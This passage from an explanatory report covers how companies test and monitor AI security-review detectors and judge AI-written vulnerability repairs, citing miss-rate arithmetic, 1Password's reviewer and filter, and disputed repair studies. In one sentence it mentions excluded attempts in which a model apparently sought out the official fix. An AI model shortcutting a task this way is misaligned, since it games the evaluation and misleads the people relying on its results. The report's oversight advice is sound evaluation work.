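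If 1% of 20,000 changes a year are vulnerable, a 10% miss rate lets 20 vulnerable changes through and a 1% miss rate lets two through. Two might be acceptable in an internal dashboard but not in the code that checks passwords. Trębacz similarly says in her talk that different parts of a codebase need different levels of scrutiny.

Most companies don't have 299 serious, unpublished flaws to test with, so they can't show that a detector meets the pass mark for use as the only check. It makes sense for them to keep another check in place. Two detectors that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss 1% only if their misses were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.3, they would miss 3.7%.

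### Finding misses after deployment

The acceptance test covers one version of the detector on one set of flaws. Once the detector is in use, the company can keep measuring its miss rate by seeding, which means adding known flaws to the ordinary stream of changes. For example, a security engineer might remove a length check that the company once had to add from a copy of the current code, then submit the edited code as a routine change. The release system has to stop these changes from shipping, whether or not the detector flags them. At five seeded flaws a week, the company would need 12 weeks to collect 59 results.

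Seeded flaws should look like ordinary work. If they all come from one account or have unusually short descriptions, the detector may respond to those signs instead of the code.

Real flaws that surface later are also useful for testing the detector. When somebody finds a vulnerability in code that passed review, the company should identify the change that introduced it and look up the log of that review. The log should record the model version, the prompt, the files the detector opened and every finding, including those it didn't show anyone. The company needs these details because the remedy depends on what went wrong.

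| What the log shows | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The detector never opened the relevant code | A larger budget, or smaller scans |
| It read the code and reported nothing | A different model or kind of check |
| It found the flaw but discarded it | A lower cutoff, or a change to the filter |
| It reported the flaw and a person dismissed it | Clearer reports, or more time for review |

These records also give a minimum miss rate. If the detector caught 40 real flaws in a year's changes and people later found 10 more, it missed at least 20%. The true figure is probably higher, because some flaws will take years to find.

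*Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) describes a working version of this monitoring. 1Password, which makes a password manager, has its own AI security reviewer. After each change closes, the system collects the security team's reactions to the reviewer's findings. It also collects any comments the team left on lines the reviewer hadn't flagged, which may reveal problems it missed.

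About two-thirds of the reactions were negative. The most common problem, in about a third of the rejected findings, was that the reviewer had flagged a real issue that code in another file already protected against. 1Password therefore added an agent that searches the repository for evidence against each finding. To discard a finding, the agent has to cite real code and choose a reason from a short list. Findings it can't disprove go to the developers.

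In its first month, the agent discarded nearly nine in ten findings. This greatly reduced the noise, but Barker points out that nobody can object to a finding they never see. 1Password keeps a record of every discarded finding. In its tests, the agent automatically fails if it dismisses a real flaw as a negligible risk.

A company with a filter like this should regularly read a random sample of what it discards. If a sample of 59 findings includes no real flaws, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all discarded findings are real. But 5% of 1,000 discarded findings would still be 50 flaws, so a busy system needs a larger sample.

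### Retesting when the model changes

The contract should require the vendor to keep the model version fixed and give notice before changing it. The company should repeat the acceptance test after any change to the model, prompt, tools or budget. A newer model isn't always better at finding vulnerabilities. In Li and colleagues' test, IRIS found fewer known flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4.

The company can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same flaws and counting the flaws that only one of them finds. Suppose the new version finds two flaws that the old one missed, but misses ten that the old one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the company should probably keep the old version while it investigates.

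Testing the detector every day on a set of about 20 flaws can reveal a sudden change that the vendor didn't announce. The company should keep a separate set for the full test and add new flaws to it, because the old ones may end up in a later model's training data.

### Watching whether people stop looking

A detector can make oversight worse if people stop reading code that it has cleared. There is only thin evidence that this happens. In her talk, Trębacz says that OpenAI has started to see people rely on its reviewer as proof that code is safe to deploy. The company measures the problem indirectly by monitoring how many issues remain after review, and she describes the problem as not very prominent so far. She gives no figures, and the count may miss issues that nobody has noticed.

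A more direct test is to seed the code with flaws that the company knows the detector misses and count how many the human reviewers find. The company should do this before introducing the detector and every few months afterwards. If reviewers found 60% of these flaws at first and 30% a year later, the detector has probably made them less careful, and the company can no longer count human review as a second check. With 50 flaws in each test, a drop of that size would be well outside the margin of error.

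Other signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Reviewers who approve cleared changes within seconds, or who no longer comment on lines the detector didn't flag, may have stopped reading that code. Faster reviews could also mean that the changes are smaller. The company could hide the detector's verdict until the reviewer has submitted their own, at least for a random sample of changes. This keeps the two reviews separate and shows how many flaws the reviewer finds without help.

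### AI repairs need a test of their own

Many detectors can also repair the flaws they find. Unlike a tool that only reports flaws, one that writes repairs can add new flaws as well as miss existing ones, so under DO-178C it falls in the strictest row of the table. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper from an aviation software forum, explains that such a tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output.

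How well AI repairs work is disputed. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws that each needed changes in several places. The analysis covers 6,080 attempts and excludes another 400 in which a model had apparently looked for the official fix.

| Result | Share of repairs |
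|---|---:|
| Fixed the flaw with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of fully successful repairs rose to 31% when the models received only correct information, and fell to 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the repair.

Trail of Bits, a security company, objected that some of the study's prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models didn't use their highest reasoning settings. Wheeler summarises its review in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Trail of Bits found that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted blocked the attack supplied with the task, but acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates how many were full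 repairs.

Wrong instructions explain only a little of the low success rate, because correct information raised it by just five points. The limits on testing and reasoning could matter more. The 6,080 attempts also covered only six flaws, and success rates varied widely among them, so the results can't show how models would do on other flaws.

*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin) points out that 1Password's study has no human success rate for comparison, and that the first human repair was also defective in the only two projects where the paper lets readers check. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the study's arithmetic errors and neglect of earlier research. 1Password has also given conflicting accounts of its hypothesis. The original paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels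 and Hoodlet), predicted a failure rate above 30%, but the company later summarised the prediction as a success rate above 67%.

Tests on a wider range of flaws have produced better results. Wheeler reports that the best agent in *PatchBench* correctly repaired 59% of 213 flaws in C and C++ code, and that 31% were not repaired by any agent. Grading repairs only by whether they stopped the supplied attack inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found that the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws planted in DARPA's contest, up from 33 for an agent tested in 2025. AI repairs are therefore often correct, but not often enough for a company to apply them without checking them.

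Wheeler says AI can be especially good at repairs confined to a few neighbouring lines, like the one to `save_name`, but advises developers not to assume it can correctly fix every vulnerability. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify repairs by running the code and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

A company should treat each AI repair as a new change. It should rerun the original attack and several variations, run the project's ordinary tests, and send the repair back through review, preferably by a tool that didn't write it. If the flaw is complex, someone who knows the code also needs to read the repair, which may cancel much of the saving from using AI. Each repair attempt cost less than three dollars in 1Password's study, but the original paper argues that anyone who understands the code well enough to check a complex repair could often have written a correct one.
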